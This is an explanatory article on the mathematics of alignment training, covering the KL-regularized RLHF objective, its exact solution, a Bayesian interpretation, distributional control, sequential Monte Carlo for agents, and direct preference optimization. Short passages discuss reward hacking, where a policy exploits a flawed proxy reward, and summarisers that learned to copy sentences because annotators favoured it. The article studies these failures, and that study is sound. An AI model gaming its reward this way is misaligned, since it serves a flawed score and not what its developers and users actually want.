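# Alignment training methods derived from mathematical analysis of the objective

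## The objective being analysed and its exact solution

Developers build a chat model by first training a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text, then training it further so that people find its answers useful and acceptable. The part of this further training that uses human preferences is commonly called alignment training. Most of its methods score the model's responses, make the high-scoring ones more probable, and penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. A formula combines these aims into an objective, a single quantity that training tries to increase. This objective is simple enough that one can derive mathematically which model would maximise it.

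A method is derived from its objective when someone writes the objective down, solves for the maximiser or proves a bound on the errors, and reads an algorithm off the result. Tuning by trial starts from a procedure that roughly works and adjusts it until the benchmark scores improve. For example, Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a recipe called DAPO that gives no further credit for raising a token's probability by more than 28 per cent in one update, or for lowering it by more than 20 per cent. The upper limit is looser because a tighter one discourages the model from exploring unlikely tokens, but both percentages are settings rather than results derived from the objective. Derived methods have settings too, but they also have a list of premises that one can check.

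### A language model as a policy

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each one depending on the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers write this distribution as π(y|x) and call it a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. Here the whole response counts as one action.

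A model trained only to predict text is a policy for continuing documents, which differs from answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had no further training, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which also had the later stages of training, gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

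The first of those later stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses that people write or select. As *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) notes, preference training usually starts from the resulting model and measures drift against it. When used to measure drift, this model is called the reference policy, π_ref.

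### From comparisons to a score

Good demonstrations are expensive, and comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one. So developers sample two responses to the same prompt from the fine-tuned model and ask a person to pick the better one. These choices are noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reports agreement rates between annotators of 68 and 72 per cent from two well-known projects.

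To turn noisy picks into numbers, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which every response has a hidden score r(x, y) and the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88 per cent chance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats this model as a tractable likelihood for comparisons, not as a claim that human values are a single number.

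A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the common design, in which developers take the fine-tuned language model, add a linear layer that outputs a single number, and train the resulting model to minimise −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the collected pairs, where y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l the one the annotator rejected. This is logistic regression on score differences. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher.

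The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for a given prompt does not change the fit. A raw score of 3 on one prompt is therefore not comparable with a 3 on another. The reward model is also trained on a limited set of comparisons and has to extrapolate to every other response. Its output is a proxy reward, which can differ from the true reward, meaning what the designers want.

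### Adding a penalty for drift

A policy that maximised the reward score alone would put all of its probability on the single highest-scoring response to each prompt. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward, leaving a model too limited to be much of a language model. With an imperfect reward the collapse is worse, because the top-scoring response may be one that the reward model scores far too highly.

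The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref),

with the average E over responses drawn from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π || π_ref) is the average, again over responses from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, meaning how many times more likely training has made a response. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts its weight on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The number β > 0 sets the price of leaving. This is the KL-regularized objective, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the procedure that collects the comparisons, fits the reward model and then trains the policy on this objective.

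Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy close to the distribution on which the reward model is accurate and preserves the diversity of the responses. Many other measures of distance between distributions could be justified the same way, but for a theorist the KL divergence stands out because the resulting problem has an exact solution.

Another version of the objective maximises the expected reward subject to a hard limit, KL(π || π_ref) ≤ Δ. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, 2024) uses this form. Both forms give the same family of solutions, since each binding limit Δ corresponds to some penalty weight β. Notation for the weight varies. Most papers multiply the divergence by β, but *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) multiplies it by 1/β, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty.

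The formula does not depend on where r comes from, so the solution below also holds when a program computes the reward. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer and return 1 or 0. Lambert lists training on such verifiable rewards as a separate stage of current practice, alongside preference training.

### Deriving the optimum

Fix a prompt x. The trick is to write down a candidate answer and show that the objective measures the distance to it. Define

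π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The sum runs over all possible responses, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the candidate:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Put this into the objective. Inside the average there is now β log(π*/π_ref) from the reward and −β log(π/π_ref) from the penalty. The reference policy cancels, and what remains is −β log(π/π*) plus a constant:

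J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π*).

The first term does not involve π. The second is never positive, because a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are the same distribution (Gibbs' inequality). So π* is the unique maximiser, and the best achievable value is β log Z. The appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* uses this argument. Zhao derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. That is quicker to write but shows only where the maximum lies, whereas the identity also gives the exact shortfall of every other policy, in units of β.

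π* has several names in the literature. Murphy calls it a tilted distribution, *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) treats it as an energy-based model with the reward as negative energy, and Korbak and colleagues read it as a Bayesian posterior with the reference policy as the prior. "Reward-tilted distribution" is the most literal description, because π* is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then renormalised.

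Adding a constant to every reward multiplies Z and all the numerators by the same factor, so the optimum does not change and the reward model's arbitrary zero point does not affect it. The solution depends on the rewards only through r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but, as Zhao remarks, the probability of a long sequence can be astronomically small, which in practice has much the same effect.

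### Three responses, worked by hand

For example, a prompt might have only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy produces A most of the time, but the reward model scores C highest. With β = 1, the values of π_ref exp(r/β) for A, B and C are 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739, which sum to Z = 2.154.

| Response | Reference policy | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
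| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.279 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.379 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.343 | 0.66 |

The expected reward rises from 0.5 under the reference policy to 1.06 under the optimum at β = 1, and the KL divergence from the reference is 0.30. The objective is therefore 1.06 − 0.30, or about 0.77, which matches log 2.154 as the identity requires. Always answering C would give the full reward of 2 but a divergence of log 10 = 2.30, so the objective would be −0.30, which is worse than the 0.5 from leaving the reference policy untrained.

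An even split between the three responses scores 0.759, which is 0.008 below the maximum. By the identity, the KL divergence from the even split to π* is also 0.008. Yang proves the general version for the constrained problem, showing that any method with a comparable trade-off between reward and divergence must approximate the optimal solution in KL divergence.

Halving β to 0.5 moves most of the probability to C, raising the expected reward to 1.59 and the divergence to 1.06. This step adds about 0.7 of reward per unit of added divergence, compared with about 1.9 for the move from the reference policy to the optimum at β = 1. Response B's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.379 at β = 1, then falls below 0.3 at β = 0.5, even though its reward is above the reference average. A response gains probability relative to the reference policy only when its reward exceeds β log Z, which is 0.77 at β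 = 1 and 1.06 at β = 0.5. B's reward lies between these values, so at β = 0.5 it loses probability to C. As β falls further, C's probability approaches 1 (it is over 99.9 per cent at β = 0.1), while a very large β leaves the reference policy nearly unchanged.

Suppose the reward model is wrong about C, whose true reward is −1 instead of 2. The expected true reward is 0.20 under the reference policy, 0.04 under the optimum at β = 1 and −0.39 under the optimum at β = 0.5, while the expected proxy reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06 to 1.59. This over-optimization, or reward hacking, is not a failure of the training algorithm, because the policy is the exact solution at each β. The penalty limits the damage only by keeping the policy close to the reference.

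### Why nobody can compute Z for real text

Z takes one line of arithmetic to compute when there are only three possible responses, but a language model has far too many to sum over. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different responses of 20 tokens, and most useful answers are longer than that. Each prompt also has its own Z.

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy, so it can be estimated by sampling, but rare responses can dominate the average. In the example, C turns up in one draw out of ten but contributes a third of Z at β = 1 and two thirds at β = 0.5. If the responses that dominate turn up once in a billion draws, an estimate from a few thousand samples will miss them and be far too low. Rafailov and colleagues say that Z, usually called the partition function, still takes a lot of computation to estimate, and that this makes the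 formula hard to use directly.

Training does not require knowing Z, because β log Z does not depend on π. Usually, the developer samples responses from the current policy, gives each one the score r − β log(π/π_ref), and adjusts the network to make the better-scoring ones more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the classic algorithm for this, limits the size of each adjustment. Every term in the score is available, so the procedure can move towards π* without evaluating it. However, the remaining distance to π* is log Z − J/β, which cannot be calculated because Z is unknown.

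Z also cancels in the ratio of the probabilities of any two responses to the same prompt. For example, at β = 1 the odds of C against A under π* are (0.1/0.6) × e². The training loss in direct preference optimization is based on this cancellation.

### What to ask of a derivation

For this formula and each method that grew out of it or in reaction to it, we can ask what was actually derived, what the derivation assumes, and whether trained models behave as derived.

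The exact solution π* is the policy that maximises the KL-regularized objective for one prompt, one reward function r and one value of β. The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* calls a "general non-parametric policy class". A real network has a fixed number of parameters and shares them across all prompts, so, as Korbak and colleagues note, π* may lie outside what it can represent. The derivation also takes r as given, so it shows how to trade reward against drift but not whether the reward is worth having.

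The behaviour of trained models is the hardest of the three to check, partly because Z cannot feasibly be computed and partly because the true reward depends on human judgements that cannot be observed directly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits Gao and colleagues with one workaround, which replaces the human annotators with a large "gold" reward model. Researchers can then train a policy on a proxy and measure how the gold score changes, but this assumes that the gold model errs in roughly the way people do.

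## The KL penalty read as Bayesian inference

Developers were using the KL penalty on language models before they agreed on what it was for. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the motivation for it was "not widely understood" and proposed that training with the penalty is Bayesian inference, in which one starts from a prior distribution and updates it on evidence. In their account, the reference policy is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the reward-tilted distribution is the updated distribution, or posterior. The idea goes back to earlier work in control theory, which some of the people who first used the penalty knew.

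### How the penalty came into use

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next note of a melody, but 63 per cent of the notes it produced belonged to segments that repeated one note excessively. They wanted to reward the network for following rules of composition without erasing what it had learned from real songs, so they borrowed the objective of KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent receives reward and is penalized for departing from a "prior policy". The network trained on songs served as the prior policy, and the resulting formula is the KL-regularized objective divided by β.

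The excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners rated the new melodies as more pleasing. For comparison, the team also trained a network on the composition rules alone. The notes that network chose had an average log probability of −3.65 under the original network, or about 0.026 per note, the same as picking at random among the 38 possible actions.

Three years later Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to a GPT-2 language model with 774 million parameters, using a reward model trained on human choices. They said that the penalty encourages varied output and keeps the policy where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task itself, because annotators judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic.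 They wrote down the exact optimum but did not interpret it in Bayesian terms.

### Why reward alone collapses

A policy that maximises reward alone gives only the top-scoring response, even when the reward is perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley note that this distribution collapse does not come from poor exploration either, since sampling responses evenly from the whole space would not change the optimum. They also point to milder forms that researchers had seen in translation, summarisation, dialogue, code generation and other tasks, where training on reward made the text less fluent, less varied and more repetitive.

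One might object that someone who asks for a summary wants the best one, so a policy that always gives it has done its job. Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that there is a case for this. They reply that a model with a full distribution over answers also gives usable estimates of its own uncertainty, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor. The first reply is better. The second slightly misses the objection, because a collapsed policy would give the highest-reward output, which need not be the most probable one.

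### An event to condition on

Bayes' rule needs an event that the evidence reports. Korbak, Perez and Buckley take theirs from control as inference, a framework that recasts decision problems as problems about probability. They introduce a yes-or-no "optimality variable" O and stipulate, for each response y,

P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β).

(They set β = 1 and absorb it into the reward.) A probability cannot exceed 1, so r must never be positive. Bayes' rule then gives

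P(y | O = 1) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / P(O = 1),

which is the reward-tilted distribution, with the normalising constant Z now playing the part of P(O = 1). If r is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then O = 1 simply means "this text is inoffensive", and the posterior is what the reference policy writes, given that it writes something inoffensive.

The three-response example from the previous section fits this scheme once we subtract 2 from every reward, so that none is positive. With β = 1:

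| Response | Prior | Shifted reward | P(O = 1 given y) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.279 |
| B | 0.3 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.110 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.343 |

The products sum to 0.292, which is P(O = 1), and the posterior matches the optimum computed earlier. One can also sample from the posterior by drawing responses from the reference policy and keeping each with the probability in the fourth column. About 29 per cent of draws are kept.

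For real text nobody can sum over all responses, so Korbak, Perez and Buckley bound P(O = 1) from below. Multiply and divide each term of the sum by π(y), which turns it into an average over the trained policy, then apply Jensen's inequality (the log of an average is at least the average of the logs):

log P(O = 1) ≥ E[r(y)/β] − KL(π || π_ref).

The right-hand side is the KL-regularized objective divided by β. By the identity in the previous section, it is smaller than the left-hand side by exactly KL(π || π*), so raising the objective tightens the bound and moves the policy towards the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference. Because they cannot write down the posterior, they search a family of distributions they can handle, here those the network can represent, for the one closest to it.

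### What licenses the likelihood

The definition of O is a stipulation, and a similar one can make any policy a posterior if its density ratio to the reference policy has a maximum. If P(O = 1 | y) is defined as the density ratio divided by that maximum, Bayes' rule returns the policy. This works as well for a policy that exploits errors in the reward model as for a good one. The Bayesian form therefore doesn't justify a policy by itself, and the justification depends on whether exp(r/β) measures something worth conditioning on.

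If the reward is a classifier's log probability and β = 1, exp(r) is a probability and can serve as the likelihood of O. Bradley-Terry scores are harder to interpret this way because exp(r) is not a probability. The ratio exp(r₁)/exp(r₂) gives the odds that an annotator prefers one response to another, but O is supposed to be a fact about one response. One way to get such a fact is to fix a rival response y₀. The probability that an annotator prefers y to y₀ is σ(r(y) − r(y₀)), which is nearly proportional to exp(r(y)) when y₀ scores far above every other response. At β = 1, the posterior is then roughly the distribution of the reference policy's responses, given that an annotator preferred the response to an extremely good competitor. This is a coherent target, but few people have it in mind when they set up a training run.

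The Bayesian reading is even harder to justify for other values of β. Setting β = 0.5 squares the likelihood, as if one had observed the event twice, independently. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.03 for summarising Reddit posts, with rewards scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 over the reference policy's outputs. Under the exact solution, a one-standard-deviation advantage in reward multiplies a summary's odds against another by exp(1/0.03), about 3 × 10^14, which is far stronger evidence than any human judgement of a summary provides.

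The requirement that r never be positive is harmless. If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so the rewards have a largest value. Subtracting it from every reward meets the requirement without changing the optimum. The shift changes only P(O = 1), so that number has no meaning of its own unless the reward was already a log probability.

### When training stops early

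The inequality holds for every policy, so a half-trained model still gives a valid bound, even if it is far from the posterior. Ziegler and colleagues measured how close training gets to the posterior, using a smaller GPT-2 model and a known reward, the log odds that a classifier gives to a text being positive. They estimated the optimum directly by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, the number in their main experiments, their policies still earned significantly less reward than the best available at the same KL divergence. More training largely closed the gap.

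As β varies, the exact posteriors achieve the highest possible expected reward at each KL divergence from the reference policy. A policy with lower expected reward at the same divergence is therefore not the posterior for any β. If an interrupted run produces such a policy, the result cannot be interpreted as a Bayesian update on less evidence.

The team could check this only at modest divergences, because the number of samples needed for the reweighting grows roughly as the exponential of the KL divergence. At 10 nats (units of natural logarithm), the level they chose for the sentiment task with human labels, the reweighting needs about 22,000 samples per prompt.

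They also found that runs with the same reward and β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which would not have happened if every run had reached its posterior. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and had a controller adjust β during training until the policy reached it. In Bayesian terms, they fixed how far to move from the prior and adjusted the strength of the evidence to match.

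### Choosing a target, then reaching it

The Bayesian reading is most useful for separating what Korbak and colleagues call modelling, deciding which distribution the model should have, from inference, finding a way to sample from it. Either step can fail alone, and Ziegler's experiments include an example of each. The gap in the sentiment task was a failure of inference. In summarisation, the target itself was the problem. The trained models copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent on news articles. Annotators preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96 per cent of comparisons for Reddit and 84 per cent for news, possibly because copying is a quick sign of accuracy. Because the target favoured copying, better optimisation would have produced more of it.

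Once the target is a separate choice, it need not come from a reward at all. Suppose a chatbot must never swear and may otherwise behave as before. Following work by Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2021), one can set

π*(y) = π_ref(y) b(y) / Z,

with b = 1 for allowed text and b = 0 for text that contains a curse. (The sentence in the paper that defines b has the two values the wrong way round, as the sentence after it makes clear, and the slip survives in Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, his doctoral thesis.) If the reference policy swears in 5 per cent of its responses, Z is 0.95 and every clean response becomes about 1.05 times as likely. The relative odds of clean responses do not change, so there is no collapse. This is also the smallest change that meets the rule. For any policy that never swears, KL(π || π_ref) equals KL(π || π*) − log Z, which is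 least when π is π*.

Generative Distributional Control (GDC), developed by Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, trains a network to match such targets. It minimises KL(π* || π), which averages over the target's responses, whereas the KL-regularized objective amounts to minimising KL(π || π*), which averages over the policy's. In the three-response example, a policy that always answers C has KL(π || π*) = 1.07, a moderate penalty for dropping A and B altogether. KL(π* || π) is infinite for the same policy, because the target still produces A and B. Under a hard constraint, KL(π || π*) is infinite instead, because a network gives every text at least a tiny probability, including the forbidden ones. It therefore cannot serve as a training loss, while KL(π* || π) stays finite and is only 0.05 for the untrained chatbot.

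The drawback is that the average is now over a distribution that nobody can yet sample from. Developers usually draw responses from the current policy, weight each by π_ref(y)b(y)/π(y), and train the network to imitate the weighted sample. These weights can make the training signal very noisy. Korbak's later work with the GDC researchers used a baseline, a noise-reduction technique from reinforcement learning. Korbak also describes a method that needs no reward maximisation, in which developers score the pretraining text for acceptability and train the model from the start to imitate text given its score. He found that this gave better alignment and more resistance to adversarial prompts than the other ways of pretraining with feedback that he compared.

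### Sampling without training

One can sample from a posterior by changing how one draws from the network, without changing its weights. For the swearing rule, discarding any response that contains a curse and drawing again gives exact samples from π* and takes an average of 1/0.95 draws per reply. For a reward, the procedure under the table works the same way but needs more draws as the evidence gets stronger. The example needs 3.4 draws per reply at β = 1 and 6.6 at β = 0.5, and real text can need astronomically many. Korbak and colleagues treat these decoding-time methods and training as two families of inference for the same target.

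Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, turned that observation into a method for models that developers can reach only through a paid interface and so cannot train. The method applies to an agent that takes a series of actions in an environment, such as a simulated shop. The prior is the unmodified agent's distribution over whole runs, and the target weights each run by exp(total reward/β). They start 15 runs in parallel. Partway through, they give each run a weight and draw 15 runs from the weighted set with replacement, which tends to copy promising runs and drop poor ones. This is sequential Monte Carlo, a standard family of sampling methods for processes that unfold in time. The weights depend on a value function, which estimates how much more reward a run will earn. The team learns this function by fine-tuning a small open model on past runs.

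They compared the method (AMC) with a single run and with best-of-15, which keeps the highest-scoring of 15 independent runs. All the agents below used the same prompting style, and the scores are means over three trials.

| Environment | Agent | Single run | Best-of-15 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
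| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.311 | 0.347 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft (crafting recipes) | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

AMC beat best-of-15 in eight of the nine comparisons, although most of the improvement over a single run came from having 15 tries. On the same 3-billion-parameter base model, AMC outperformed GRPO, a widely used KL-regularized training algorithm, once it had 25 runs per task. AMC ran on two workstation GPUs, while GRPO needed eight data-centre GPUs. GPT-4.1-mini with AMC scored higher on SciWorld than GPT-5.1 with best-of-15, at a third of the cost ($0.06 against $0.18).

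It is less clear how far these results support the Bayesian theory, because the implementation departs from it in several places. In the theory, the value function is the log of the average of exp(future reward/β). Hwang and colleagues instead fit a plain prediction of future reward, and they train it only on the best of several runs per task. Most importantly, they report the highest-reward run of the 15, which is not a draw from the posterior. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and an agent succeeds 30 per cent of the time. At β = 1, a posterior sample succeeds 54 per cent of the time, while the best of 15 independent runs succeeds 99.5 per cent.

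They prove that resampling helps the average run, but note that the proof does not extend to the best run. With two runs, one certain to succeed and one certain to fail, resampling at β = 1 loses the good run about 7 per cent of the time. A similar loss of good runs may explain the TextCraft result for GPT-5.1. Hwang's team suggest that GPT-5.1's runs were short and already strong, so the value function had little variety to learn from, and that AMC then discarded good runs.

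### What the reading leaves unexplained

Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge two gaps in the Bayesian account. It does not explain why expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π || π_ref) throughout training, as Bai and colleagues (2022) had found. It also offers little help in choosing hyperparameters, the settings of a training run. For example, it gives no reason to prefer β = 0.03 to β = 3, because it takes β as given and applies equally to either value.

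Part of the square-root pattern follows from the exact solution. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the posterior at β raises the mean reward by s²/β and has a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain equals s√(2KL). For other distributions, the formula holds approximately when the divergence is small. For the three-response example, it predicts gains of 0.52 at β = 1 and 0.98 at β = 0.5, and the true gains are 0.56 and 1.09. The formula applies to a series of finished runs with different β, whereas Bai's finding is about a single run as it progresses. Ziegler's measurements show that a policy in the middle of training need not be a posterior.

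### Does divergence minimisation explain the success?

Korbak and colleagues also conclude that the KL-regularized objective succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Their argument, which they call a double dissociation, is that reinforcement learning without divergence minimisation leads to degenerate text, while divergence minimisation without reinforcement learning, as in GDC, works well. Korbak adds in his thesis that the objective is not standard reinforcement learning, since the penalty lowers a response's effective reward as the policy makes that response more likely.

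No experiment on the KL-regularized objective could settle whether it is better described as reinforcement learning or as Bayesian inference, because the two descriptions differ only by a constant and a scale factor. The evidence has to come from related methods such as GDC, which supports a narrower conclusion than the argument claims. GDC doesn't need a policy that maximises expected reward, but it still needs a signal of what people want, in the form of b or some other factor in the target. Without that factor, the target is the reference policy and there is nothing to train. GDC therefore supports only the conclusion that a target can avoid collapse by keeping the reference policy's distribution among outputs that the evidence does not distinguish, and that reinforcement learning is one of several ways to approach such a target.

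Whether a policy collapses without the full KL penalty depends on how it is trained and sampled. Jaques and colleagues tested an objective that added the song network's log probability to the reward but left out the entropy term, the part of the penalty that favours variety. The optimum of that objective is deterministic, so in theory the policy collapses. In practice, they sampled notes at random according to the learned values, which supplied the variety that the objective lacked. Listeners liked the results as much as those of the best method derived from the full objective, and rated both above another algorithm derived from it. Early stopping can also help, since a policy that starts at π_ref and trains briefly has little time to collapse, and some later recipes omit the KL term altogether.

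## Direct preference optimization: turning the exact solution into a training loss

In the usual RLHF pipeline, developers fit a reward model to human comparisons and then train a policy on its scores. The exact solution gives the one optimal policy for each reward function, and its inverse recovers the rewards from that policy, up to a constant for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) uses this inverse to fit the policy to the comparisons in one step, without training a separate reward model.

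### Solving for the reward

The derivation of the optimum already produced a formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. When we substitute the formula for both rewards, β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels:

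P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) ).

The only unknowns left are probabilities that a language model assigns to a response, and those are cheap to compute.

The equation describes the optimal policy, which nobody has yet, so Rafailov and colleagues treat it as a statistical model with an unknown in it. They replace π* with a network π_θ, where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and look for the θ that makes the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. In practice it means minimising the average, over all recorded pairs, of

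−log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ),

where y_w is again the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. This is the loss for training a reward model, with β times the log density ratio in place of the score. That quantity is the policy's implicit reward.

We can check the substitution on the three-response example, in which A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

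| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 1 | Implicit reward at β = 1 | Implicit reward at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.279 | −0.77 | −1.06 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.379 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.343 | 1.23 | 0.94 |

The implicit rewards differ from the original ones, but the gaps between responses are the same. At β = 1, B beats A with probability σ(1) = 0.73 and C beats A with probability σ(2) = 0.88, the same probabilities as under the original rewards.

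The gaps in the last column are also the same, although the optimum at β = 0.5 gives C 66 per cent of the probability instead of 34. A developer therefore cannot use the comparisons to choose β. The comparisons determine the reward gaps, and β sets how far the policy must move to match them. The loss has no separate KL term. The penalty's weight, β, enters only as the factor that converts differences in log density ratio into reward gaps, so halving it doubles the difference needed to account for the same choices.

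### Why the substitution loses nothing

Rewards may need to be shifted by a constant before they can be written as log density ratios, because a policy's probabilities must add up to one. At β = 1, implicit rewards of exactly 0, 1 and 2 would require probabilities of 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739, which add up to 2.154. Subtracting log 2.154, or 0.77, from each reward makes the probabilities add up to one and gives the β = 1 column of the table.

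Rafailov and colleagues generalize this. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. As the first section showed, such a difference changes neither the fit to the comparisons nor the optimal policy. In Theorem 1, they show that if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, each class of equivalent reward functions contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any member of the class gives this function.

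The class contains only one reward function of this form. If two of them differed by f(x), their policies would differ by the factor exp(f(x)/β) on every response to x. Each policy's probabilities add up to one, so the factor must be 1 and f(x) must be zero.

Every policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, at every stage of training, so this optimality does not show that DPO has worked. At the start, for example, π_θ equals π_ref, which is optimal for an implicit reward of zero on every response. The implicit reward must also agree with what annotators prefer, and only fitting the comparisons can ensure that.

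The same substitution works when annotators rank several responses. Rankings are usually modelled with Plackett-Luce, which assumes that an annotator picks a favourite from the whole set with probability proportional to exp(r), then picks from the rest in the same way until all are ranked. Z(x) cancels at each pick. With two responses, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

### How the loss moves the policy

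For a single pair, a training step moves the parameters in the direction

β σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) × (∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)),

where r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ marks the change in θ that raises a quantity fastest. The bracket makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) is the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the annotator would have chosen the other response. It is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training. It falls to 0.12 for a pair that the policy ranks correctly by 2 points, and rises to 0.88 for one that it ranks wrongly by 2 points. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong.

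The reference policy affects training only through this factor, because its parameters are frozen and it contributes nothing to the bracket. Without the factor, training would make chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, regardless of the starting point. Rafailov and colleagues tried roughly that as a baseline, called unlikelihood, and on Reddit posts it produced summaries that mostly repeated the word "when". They attribute this to the unconstrained push on rejected responses. A log probability has no lower bound, so the baseline can always reduce its loss by making a rejected response less likely.

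The factor also determines where training settles when annotators disagree. Suppose a share p of annotators prefer B to A, and the policy's implicit rewards predict a share s. The pairs labelled B widen the gap between the implicit rewards of B and A with strength p(1 − s), and the pairs labelled A narrow it with strength (1 − p)s. The net push is p − s, so training settles when s = p. In the example, p is 0.73 and s starts at 0.5, so the push starts at 0.23 and fades to zero as the gap reaches 1. If the annotators all agree, the push doesn't reach zero at any finite gap, a problem discussed in the next section.

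Other methods proposed at about the same time also avoid reinforcement learning but lack this property. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several, including SLiC-HF. One term of the SLiC-HF loss trains the policy until the log probability of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by a margin δ, and a second term trains it to imitate good responses. Without the second term, the gap that minimizes the loss is δ whether 51 or 99 per cent of annotators agree on the better response. Under DPO, the optimal gap between the log density ratios is the log odds of agreement divided by β, and the log odds are 0.04 for 51 per cent and 4.6 for 99. Someone has to choose δ, while the log odds follow from the Bradley-Terry model. This is an advantage for DPO only if the amount of disagreement measures how close two responses are in quality.

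### What drops out of the pipeline

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that DPO needs no separate reward model because it trains the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO also doesn't require reinforcement learning or sampling new responses during training.

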